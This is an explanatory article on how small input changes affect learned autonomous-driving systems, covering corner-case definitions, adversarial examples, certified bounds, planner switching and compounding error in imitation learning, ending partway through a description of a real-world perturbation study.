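# Sensitivity of learned driving systems to small input changes, and the search for inputs that trigger a given corner case

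## The problem of contriving a test case

A learned driving system is driving software that uses neural networks for some or all of the processing between the sensor data and the steering and braking. Engineers test these systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators, and much of that testing concerns corner cases, which are rare situations that a car still has to handle. To run such a test, engineers must first get the car into the rare situation. This is hard because two inputs that look almost the same to a person can lead a driving system to behave quite differently. Sensitivity is how much the output or the driving changes for a given change in input. The change in input is called a perturbation, and it is usually small by some stated measure.

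*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical car that can take either a wide road or a narrow alley. The testers want to know how the car copes with the alley, but its planner (the part of the software that chooses where to drive) rates the wide road as better, so the car keeps taking the wide road. Before they can test the car in the alley, they have to set up the scene so that the planner rates the wide road as the worse choice.

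The argument behind the example has two premises: a corner case may become active only after a very specific sequence of inputs, and the planner may respond very differently to small changes in those inputs. Testers therefore cannot rely on the right conditions occurring in the real world. If a pedestrian steps out half a second late, the car may not perform the manoeuvre they came to observe. Both premises are necessary, because testers could reach a narrow condition by trial and correction if the planner responded smoothly, and even a highly sensitive planner would meet a broad condition most of the time.

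Koopman and Wagner made this point about non-deterministic planners, which can produce different plans for the same situation. They listed learning algorithms as a separate challenge, so their paper should not be read as claiming that neural networks cause the problem. Three years later, Koopman discussed both in a blog post, *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), excerpted from a paper he wrote with Aaron Kane and Jen Black. The post covers randomised path planning and perception software that fails badly on subtle variations in the data, whether from adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to fool a network) or from slight haze or defocus. Such software may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another image that looks almost identical to a human.

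He also pointed out that a car can pass a test by chance. An observer outside the car cannot tell whether it avoided a pedestrian because it detected and steered around them or because a random planner happened to pick a path that went elsewhere.

Part of the 2016 account now needs correcting, at least for two well-known open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that both planners are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same plan. Results still vary because the parts of the software run at their own pace and exchange messages, so the planner works from a slightly different set of messages on each run. In one simulated scene, the car had to get past a stationary vehicle while another vehicle waited at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the waiting vehicle. In the other four, it planned to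 pull up alongside that vehicle, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit it. A planner with no randomness of its own can therefore still spoil a test if small differences in its input make it choose a different manoeuvre. For these systems, Koopman and Wagner's argument depends more on sensitivity than on randomness.

### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

Apollo and Autoware are modular stacks, driving systems made of separate parts. Localisation works out where the car is. Perception detects traffic lights and other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will move, planning computes a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering and speed. Each module publishes its results on a shared message bus, where the others can read them. Some modules may be neural networks and others conventional code.

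An end-to-end model replaces this chain with one network that maps sensor data directly to a trajectory or to control commands. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built around a language model, so it can read text and reason in words before it outputs a driving action. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), end-to-end designs could cut development costs and avoid the defects that arise when engineers join modules, but they bring non-determinism, a lack of explanations and anomalies.

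In the alley test, testers of a modular stack can read the planner's choice off the message bus, and could even send the planner a false message that the wide road is closed. An end-to-end model may not contain a separate "take the alley" decision to read or tamper with. Testers may have to render a convincing roadblock in the camera images, then judge from the trajectory alone whether the model responded.

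### Where tests run, and what the tester controls

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks test environments by how much the tester can control. Public roads rank last because testers can't direct the surrounding traffic. A closed course lets them direct the other vehicles. A simulator gives the most control, including over weather and the map, and lets engineers test collisions without hurting anyone.

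Their notation makes the alley problem rather clear. Call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle, let $q_i$ be its state (position, speed and so on) at step $i$, and let $s_i$ be the state of everything else that moves. A scenario is the full sequence

$$(q_0, s_0), (q_1, s_1), \ldots, (q_n, s_n)$$

but a test case is only $(q_0, s_0, \ldots, s_n)$. The tester chooses where the ego vehicle starts and what the others do, and the driving system supplies $q_1$ to $q_n$. "The car is in the alley" is a condition on some later $q_k$, which is exactly the part that the tester does not set.

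Testers can start the car already in the alley, and for some purposes that is good enough. But this leaves out the decision to enter, and it assumes that a car placed partway through a manoeuvre will behave like one that drove there itself. Li and colleagues define a related property, determinacy, which means that if a system passes a manoeuvre from some state, it should also pass from every intermediate state along the way. They tested eight open autopilots for determinacy and for a second property, rationality, under which passing a critical test implies passing less critical ones. Most of the eight did not satisfy these properties, so a test that starts partway through a scenario may differ subtly from a test of the whole scenario.

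Simulated road users can either follow a script, so that their next state depends only on their present one, or react to the ego vehicle. A script keeps $s_1$ to $s_n$ under the tester's control, but the ego vehicle may arrive after the gap it was meant to respond to has closed. Reactive traffic is more realistic, but any deviation by the ego vehicle then changes what the other road users do.

A simulated test can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, engineers play back recorded data and compare the system's output with a reference. The next camera frame is the same whatever the system outputs. In a closed-loop test, as in a road test, the system's actions determine its next inputs. Many times a second, the simulator turns the control commands into motion, computes what the sensors would register from the new position, and sends that back to the system. An open-loop recording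 of an alley reproduces the alley in every run, but it can't show whether the car would have driven into it, or what would have happened after a slightly wrong turn of the wheel.

Testers usually first describe a traffic situation as a logical scenario, with ranges for its parameters. For example, an alley might be between 2.2 and 3 metres wide, and a cyclist might enter it between two and six seconds after the car. Once testers fix every value, they have a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run. A small change to these values is a perturbation of the scenario, just as brightening a few pixels is a perturbation of an image.

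Testers also differ in their access to the software. White-box testers can inspect internals such as code, or the gradients that show how a network's output changes with each input value. They can use this information to work out which way to adjust a failed attempt, and to confirm that the planner made the decision in question. Black-box testers only supply inputs and observe outputs, which is often all an outside team can do with a commercial system.

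Koopman pointed out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) that even with a conceptually perfect simulator, engineers must still decide which rare events to include in the test plan. He also counted a rare event that testers stage on a track or a road as a kind of simulation, because they are faking the event. The staged roadblock at the end of the wide road would be a simulation in this sense.

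### Corner cases and edge cases

People in the field use "corner case" and "edge case" loosely, and even careful definitions disagree. In one post, Koopman defined a corner case as a combination of normal operating parameters, such as an iced-over road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these, but the combination may be rare. He defined an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the system can handle it reasonably and safely. The icy scene is an edge case only if the combination has some novel effect on the system, but a light haze that no driver would remark on is an edge case if it blinds the perception software. An edge case stops being one once engineers have dealt with it.

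The British Standards Institution's (BSI's) *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values within a scenario. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value. The first version of the corner-case entry, from January 2020, required each value to lie within the system's capabilities and the combination to challenge them. BSI dropped that requirement within months, leaving a definition that depends only on the traffic situation and not on the system under test.

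Others don't make the distinction. An engineer at Porsche called an unusual vehicle transport a "classic corner case" simply because it is rare. *Introducing Edge Cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), presented at a European workshop, still listed how to tell edge, corner and critical cases apart as one of the questions for discussion.

Machine-learning researchers often start from the model. In *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), the description of a corner case can come from experts or directly from the limits of a method. The second idea has a mathematical form. Take an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong a prediction $\hat{y}$ is, and a weight $w$ for how much the case matters in the context $c$ of the task. A pedestrian just ahead of the bumper gets a larger weight than one far down the street. Then $x$ is a corner case if even the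 best prediction has a high expected loss after weighting:

$$\min_{\hat{y}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[ w(x, y, c)\, \ell(\hat{y}, y) \right] > \tau$$

The engineer picks the threshold $\tau$. Nobody knows the true distribution $p(y \mid x)$, so in practice the engineer has to use a model's estimate of it. Whether an input is a corner case therefore depends on both the input and the model, and the same image may no longer be one after the model is retrained.

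Koopman's more recent usage is close to this. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that a robotaxi's edge case is whatever its training data under-represents, however common it seems to a person. That includes new combinations of familiar things, such as a person, a pole and a stop sign, which are all in any decent training set. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go, but when a construction worker holds a similar sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow".

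A tester can write down "ice, low sun, heavy traffic, pedestrian" before the software exists, and the description will mean the same thing after an update. If corner cases are instead defined as "inputs on which this model does badly", the tester has to find them again for each version. The older definition is therefore more useful for aimed tests. It treats a corner case as a rare situation, often an unusual combination of ordinary conditions, that a test is meant to exercise.

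### Any failure, or one chosen condition

"Testing corner cases" can mean two different tasks. A team may want to find any input that makes the system fail, or it may want to reach a condition $C$ that it chose beforehand, which can be a situation or an internal decision such as "the planner chooses the alley". Let $T(x)$ be everything that happens, inside the software and outside it, when test $x$ runs. The first task requires any $x$ for which $T(x)$ contains a collision or some other violation, while the second requires an $x$ for which $T(x)$ contains $C$, even if the system drives well afterwards.

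Sensitivity can help testers find failures, but it can also make a given corner case harder to trigger. If a small change to a scenario makes the car manoeuvre unexpectedly, testers looking for failures get another chance of a crash, while the alley testers lose a run. The eight scenario generators that Huai and colleagues compared produced 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, of which 658 ended in a collision. That many collisions doesn't guarantee that any particular condition on a test engineer's list occurred.

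The contrast does not always hold, because some failures are also hard to trigger. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports accidents, software failures and traffic violations in four open autopilots at finely tuned relative positions and speeds, which random simulation would be unlikely to reach. Koopman and Wagner suggested fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors into a running system, as a more efficient way to reach edge cases.

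The tasks also need different evidence of success. A collision appears in the simulator's log, even if deciding who caused it takes more work, but a target condition may leave no such trace. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without adjusting anything, so the testers cannot tell whether it drove properly or recklessly. In their view, a well-designed test makes the ego vehicle change its behaviour in a way the testers can observe.

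When testers fail to set up a particular test, a pass on a harder one, such as a tighter alley, is weak evidence that the car would pass the easier one. That inference requires rationality, one of the two properties that most of the eight autopilots did not satisfy.

In day-to-day engineering, the search for any collision tends to turn into the search for a particular one, because once a collision is found, someone repairs the software and wants to see the same situation again. Huai and colleagues reran each of their 658 colliding scenarios nine times without changing the software, and only 471 collided every time. The rest were flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others although nobody has deliberately changed anything. If a flaky test passes after a repair, the repair may have worked, or the car may not have got into the same situation again.

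## Why small input changes can move a neural network's output a long way

Perception software that detects a pedestrian in one image and misses the same pedestrian in a nearly identical one has a weakness that researchers first described in image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce it:

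$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the $m$ pixel values between black (0) and white (1). Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They found a barely visible change of this kind for every image and network they tried. Changing the pixel values by about 0.0065 on average made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label pictures of quite different things as ostriches.

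Their comparison with random noise matters more for testing. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, computed for one small network, made that network misclassify every digit. Random noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, barely above the rate of about 2% on clean digits. Even when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, the classifier was still right about half the time.

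### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough for small input changes to move the output a long way, provided the input has many values. Many people at the time blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks instead.

Take an output that is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and let each input change by at most $e$. Let $m$ now stand for the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs. To push the output up as far as possible, raise every input with a positive weight by $e$ and lower every input with a negative weight by $e$. Each input then adds $e|w_i|$, and the total is

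$$\Delta_{\text{worst}} = e \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = e\,m\,n$$

Now toss a coin for each input to decide whether it goes up or down. Most of the contributions cancel. The average change in the output is zero, and its typical size is the standard deviation,

$$\Delta_{\text{random}} = e \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2} = e\,m\,\sqrt{n}$$

where the last step assumes that all the weights have the same size. The worst case is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical random case, although no single input has changed by more than $e$ in either.

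*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, an early end-to-end model built at NVIDIA that turned images from one front camera into steering commands 30 times a second. Each input image is 66 by 200 pixels with three colour planes, so $n = 39{,}600$ and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 199. The output is one divided by the turning radius in metres, so zero means driving straight ahead.

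Suppose DAVE-2 were linear and a random pattern shifted its output by 0.0001. On a straight road, the car would start to follow a curve with a radius of 10 kilometres, which no passenger would notice. The worst pattern of the same strength would shift the output by 0.0199, putting the car on a curve with a radius of about 50 metres.

The ratio of 199 is a maximum, because unequal weights lower it. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 159, and if only 100 of the inputs had nonzero weights, it would be at most 10. The argument also gives only the ratio. A network that takes larger images may have smaller weights, so its worst case need not be larger in absolute terms.

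A network can therefore look very stable under random noise, since noise reveals only the smaller of the two quantities. Random testing will also seldom find the harmful direction. In the linear version of DAVE-2 with equal weights, the chance that a random pattern of ups and downs reaches even a tenth of the worst-case shift is below one in $10^{85}$. Finding the direction requires a deliberate search, for example with the network's gradients, rather than more random tests.

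Adding random noise to the training data does little to protect a network against worst-case changes either. Goodfellow and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained this way still misclassified between 86% and 90% of digits altered by such changes, about as many as a network trained without noise.

Testers' mistakes in setting up a scene are usually neither random nor worst-case. If a cloud darkens the whole image, all the pixel values fall together, and their effects on the output cancel only to the extent that the positive and negative weights balance. The output could shift by almost any amount between zero and the worst case, which is one reason results for pixel noise are a poor guide to the size of the shift.

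### Where the linear argument stops holding

Many networks are piecewise linear. Their units pass on positive values and output zero for negative ones, so the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that change only when a unit switches on or off. Within one piece, the formula above is exact if $w$ is the local gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to build a fast attack that changes every pixel by $e$ in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. In their published example, changing pixels by the equivalent of the last bit of an 8-bit image changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a much larger image classifier.

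If this explains adversarial examples, an image and its altered version should lie on the same piece, or at least on pieces with similar slopes. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) checked this with an algorithm that finds every piece along a straight line between two inputs. In networks that classify digits and small colour photographs, the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, generally more than a random line of the same length. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average.

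They also found that networks trained to resist such attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

The arithmetic about aligned and random contributions still holds, and a single gradient step does find errors in practice. But for a real network, $e\,m\,n$ computed from the gradient at the starting image does not reliably predict how far the output will move. The ratio of 199 comes from a linear stand-in for DAVE-2, and the real ratio could be higher or lower.

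### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

The linear argument also leaves open why training should produce weights that small patterns can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the reason in the training data. They call any number computed from an image a feature, $f(x)$. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

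$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Ears and tails help identify a cat, and a faint pattern that people never notice may help too. Ordinary training rewards only agreement with the label, so the network learns to use both robust and non-robust features.

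Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a new class at random, altered the image slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

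A second version of the experiment used a fixed rule to choose the new class, so that the visible content always indicated the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. This result is more convincing than the first because anything the network had learned from the visible content would have lowered its score.

The account also explains why one network's adversarial examples often fool another, since both may have learned the same brittle features. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this with two networks trained on separate sets of digit images. Changes computed for the first network raised the second's error rate to only 5.9%, but enlarging those changes to about 0.1 per pixel raised it to 43%.

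Researchers still disagree about how much non-robust features explain. Ilyas and colleagues conceded in a footnote that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are broadly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Theorists are also still working on how general the problem is, and one recent result is *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

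An input that triggers a corner case through a feature in the data may well still trigger it after the developers retrain the model, whereas one that exploits a flaw specific to the old weights may stop working. And if a driving model relies on patterns that people don't notice, a test engineer cannot confirm by eye that two scenes are the same in the ways that affect the model's output.

### Labels that jump and trajectories that drift

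Two quantities make "sensitive" more precise. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit of change in input, among all changes up to a size $\varepsilon$ around a given input $x$:

$$L_\varepsilon(x) = \sup_{0 < \|r\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|f(x+r) - f(x)\|}{\|r\|}$$

The distance to the decision boundary applies to a system that outputs a label $k(x)$. It is the size of the smallest change that alters the label, which *DeepFool* (2015) calls the robustness of the classifier at $x$:

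$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \{\, \|r\| : k(x+r) \neq k(x) \,\}$$

A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose the top label leads by $g$, and this lead has Lipschitz constant $L$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. Then no input change smaller than $g/L$ can alter the label, provided it stays within $\varepsilon$. But when the lead is nearly zero, even a smooth network with a small $L$ can switch labels after a tiny input change that hardly moves the scores.

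These boundaries can lie in unexpected places. Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another. As they varied the distance to the other aircraft along a line, they found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a region of "weak left". Sampling points along the same line had missed it. A tester who wanted to trigger "strong left" there would have had to choose a distance within a narrow range, and might not have known that the range existed.

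A steering angle or a trajectory is continuous, so it can shift gradually where a label would jump. An input change $r$ shifts it by at most $L\|r\|$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound is small for a small enough change but may be large for a change that a person would still call small. Some end-to-end models, however, propose several trajectories and select one, and the selection can jump from one trajectory to another just as a label can.

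*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) compares models' trajectory errors before and after the camera is moved or tilted. These camera changes are large, and their effects range from a small increase in error to a roughly tenfold one. DiffusionDrive's average error rose from 0.57 metres to 0.67 when the camera was pitched 5 degrees in one direction, and to 0.96 when it was pitched 10 degrees in the other. World4Drive's rose from 0.48 metres to 1.06 when the camera was a metre higher, and to 5.01 when it was 0.7 metres lower. Because these are averages, an increase could come from a few large jumps among many small drifts.

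The same comparison includes AD-MLP, whose error stayed at 0.29 metres throughout, the lowest of all. It receives only the car's own state, such as its speed, and no camera images, so nothing that appears on the road can change its plan. Low sensitivity alone therefore does not make a driving system good.

### Trajectories that change from frame to frame

Successive camera frames are the most common source of nearly identical inputs, and a model's plan may change noticeably between them. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) measures how far successive predicted trajectories differ, a metric it calls trajectory prediction consistency, and presents a model, MomAD, that is meant to reduce the difference. Even in models designed for consistency, successive trajectories differ by a metre or more. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports differences of 1.04, 1.31 and 1.60 metres for its own model when it plans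 4, 5 and 6 seconds ahead. MomAD's were 1.19, 1.45 and 1.61 metres.

Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because the car has moved and the traffic has changed. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in half a second. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by running two versions of the same model, TransFuser, on the same recorded frames, half a second apart. The version trained in a simulator disagreed with its own previous plan 8.6 to 10.3 times as much, depending on the city, as the version trained on real data. It also reacted 1.5 to 4.9 times as strongly to darkened and compressed frames. Since the scenes were identical, the difference must come from the trained weights. It may not be typical, because the contrast shrank to a factor of 1.13 between two versions of another model, UniAD, which carries information over from earlier frames.

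Further training on 20,000 real frames closed 75% of the gap in stability. But after only 1,000 frames, the model reacted 2.4 times as strongly to darkening and 3.4 times as strongly to compression as it had before. A retrained model can therefore follow the recorded human driver more closely and still be harder to bring into a chosen test condition.

The reactions of ReCogDrive, a vision-language-action model, had fallen well below their starting level by 20,000 frames. Huang and colleagues then replaced the image with plain grey, and this also changed the plan less than before. Part of the apparent gain in stability came from the plan depending less on the camera, as AD-MLP's stability does.

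Kim and Kong (2026), in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, compared a model trained on recorded expert trajectories with one that also had smoothed versions of those trajectories as training targets. Both drove 100 simulated routes of about 300 metres in closed loop. With the smoothed targets added, the frame-to-frame variation in the curvature of the planned path fell from 0.0430 to 0.0289, steering jerk (a measure of abrupt steering) fell from 19.11 to 16.13, and collisions fell from 5.055 to 1.908 per kilometre.

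The experiment can't establish that the steadier plans caused the drop in collisions. The extra targets may have taught the model to drive better in other ways, and each model's driving determined which frames it received.

The input changes in these measurements were darkening, compression and the ordinary differences between consecutive frames. None of the measurements involved a search for the worst small change, so they don't show whether current driving systems have a ratio like the linear model's 199.

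### What robust training and certified bounds can promise

Adversarial training adds worst-case inputs to the training data and updates them as the network changes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, it cut the error rate on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the remaining errors was 81.4%, so its confidence was little help in spotting them. Ilyas and colleagues interpret robust training as keeping a network from using brittle features, which can reduce accuracy because those features help to predict the label. The digit images had 784 values each, about a fiftieth of DAVE-2's input, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to driving.

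A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no input change up to a given size can move the output by more than a stated amount. Szegedy and colleagues showed that bounding the Lipschitz constant of each layer and multiplying the results gives such a guarantee. Their bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers run from 2.75 to 11, and the product is about 792,800. This guarantees only that a change with a total length of 0.001 moves the output by no more than about 793. The bound is so loose because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as strongly as it can. As they pointed out, a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would rule them out.

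Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote in 2019 that methods covering a whole region of inputs exactly can take exponential time, while faster ones are less precise. Their own algorithm is exact and often takes seconds, but it covers only inputs along a line.

Larger images are harder to cover with a guarantee, because the same small change to every value has a greater total length. Changing every value in DAVE-2's image by one grey level out of 255 gives a Euclidean length of about 0.78. The same invisible change to a full-HD colour frame, which has some 6.2 million values, gives a length of about 9.8. A guarantee that holds up to a length of 1 would cover this change in DAVE-2's image but not in the full-HD frame.

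Even a good guarantee of this kind would not cover a pedestrian who steps out half a second late. To a tester that is a small error, but it changes thousands of pixel values by far more than any bound on faint image changes would allow. The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time, and a 30-second test at DAVE-2's frame rate contains 900 images.

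## How planning and driving feedback enlarge or hide a small change

Other software usually processes a network's output before the car moves. In a modular stack, a planner compares several possible paths and picks one. The car then moves, which changes what its sensors record next. Either step can turn a small input change into a large change in driving, or cancel its effect.

### When two paths cost almost the same

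Planners of this kind give each candidate path a cost, made up of things like delay, discomfort and closeness to obstacles, and the car follows the cheapest one. In Koopman and Wagner's example, suppose the alley costs slightly more than the wide road, and call the difference $g$. Small perception errors disturb both costs. If each cost carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between them carries noise with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The planner then picks the alley with probability

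$$P(\text{switch}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1. With a gap of 0.05, the planner picks the alley about 36% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, it does so about 0.02% of the time. The planner can therefore enlarge or hide the same noise, depending on the gap. When the choice switches, the car takes a different road, so the size of the jump depends on how far apart the paths are and hardly at all on the size of the noise.

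Assuming that the two errors are independent can overstate how often the plan switches. Haze that makes every obstacle look slightly closer would raise both costs together, and the shared error would cancel when the costs are compared. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.9, a gap of 0.05 would produce a switch 13% of the time instead of 36%.

A planner also repeats this choice many times a second. With fresh noise each time and a gap of 0.05, it would have about a 99% chance of picking the alley at least once in ten rounds. Real perception errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so this calculation overstates how often the planner would switch. Engineers can reduce switching by adding a cost for changing plans. A cost of 0.3 lowers the chance of switching from the wide road to the alley to 0.7% per round, but a car already heading for the alley then has only a 4% chance per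 round of switching back. The first choice, which still goes to the alley 36% of the time, therefore largely determines the route.

The simulated car that hit a waiting vehicle in four of 20 runs fits this pattern. The same arithmetic applies to end-to-end models that score several trajectories and choose one.

### When each action changes the next input

Many end-to-end models learn by behaviour cloning, in which developers record an expert driver and train the network to output the expert's action for each recorded input. The recordings contain only situations the expert encountered. If a small mistake takes the network into a situation the expert never encountered, it may make larger mistakes there, which take it further from the recorded situations. Researchers call this compounding error.

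Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated it as follows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in the situations the expert meets. If each of $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost, then

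$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the number of steps $T$. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the policy never recovers, it makes errors on all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. Summed over all $t$, the expected number of errors is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ for small $\varepsilon$.

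A 30-second drive at DAVE-2's rate of 30 frames per second has 900 steps. A network that makes one mistake in 10,000 frames would average 0.09 mistakes on a recording of that length. On the road, if it never recovered from a mistake, it would spend an average of 39 steps lost. Doubling the drive to a minute doubles the average number of mistakes on the recording to 0.18, but raises the average number of steps lost on the road to 153.

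Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. Ordinary driving usually stays below it because steering is a form of feedback control. A driver who notices that the car has drifted left steers right.

A simple model shows how much depends on this correction. Let $y_t$ be the car's distance from its intended line at step $t$, and let a perturbation push the car sideways by $d$ at every step:

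$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + d$$

The factor $a$ describes how the car and its software respond to an existing offset. Suppose $d$, the offset added at each step, is one millimetre. If $a = 0.9$, each step removes a tenth of the existing offset, and the car settles one centimetre off its line. If $a = 1$, nothing corrects the offset, and it reaches 10 centimetres after 100 steps. If $a = 1.05$, the software steers slightly the wrong way whenever the car is off its line, and the offset reaches 2.6 metres after 100 steps.

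An open-loop test measures something like $d$ but gives almost no information about $a$, because the recorded car never leaves its path. Two networks with the same offline error can therefore drive very differently. A perturbation may cause harm by changing how the network responds to an offset rather than by adding a steady push.

Ross and colleagues also proved a smaller bound for cases where recovery is possible. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and let $\varepsilon$ now be the error rate in the situations that the learned policy itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If a mistake costs at most 30 steps, or one second, the network above would lose at most 2.7 steps in its 30-second drive. To train the network on the situations it reaches, they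 proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The network drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the network reaches, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain.

Later theoretical results differ on how badly errors must compound. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth in error without an expert to query during training. Their result requires training with a logarithmic loss, which penalises the network more when it gives less probability to the expert's action. It also requires a deterministic expert, one network shared across all time steps, and a network capable of representing the expert.

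Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such guarantees require matching the expert's actions exactly, which is feasible for chess moves but not for steering angles. They constructed systems in which any disturbance dies away by itself, and proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can still make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished using the demonstrations, and an imitator that copies the expert closely enough to do well on the data destabilises one of them. In a simulation of one such system, a controller that did nothing eventually outperformed every learned one. Carrying out several planned actions in a row before observing again reduced the error growth, and according to the theory, more varied expert data would too.

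These results show what can happen in constructed cases. Foster and colleagues also trained a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, and found that error did not grow with longer runs. An engineer can't tell from the theory which case a particular car resembles, so someone has to test the car by driving it.

### The same perturbations on a recording and on a street

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested 72 perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat. Of these, 41 were applied to camera images and 31 to the output of LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The camera images went to a small steering network modelled on DAVE-2. The LiDAR data went to Autoware Mini, a modular stack that finds obstacles by grouping nearby points. Because that grouping is geometric and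 not learned, the LiDAR results are better evidence about planning and feedback than about the sensitivity of neural networks.

The work took more than 740 test executions in three stages, plus a retraining experiment:

- In 298 offline tests, the team altered a 128-second recording and compared each system's output with its own output on the unaltered recording.
- In 298 tests on the vehicle's computers, they replayed recorded data to check whether each perturbation ran fast enough for live use.
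- In 119 road tests, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h.
- In 30 further road tests, they compared the steering network with a version retrained on perturbed images.

The second stage removed some of the strongest candidates because they ran too slowly. A camera perturbation had to finish within 33 milliseconds and a LiDAR perturbation within 200 milliseconds. One published snow simulation needed about 35 seconds for a single point cloud. Two of the three LiDAR perturbations with the largest offline effect were never tested in driving.

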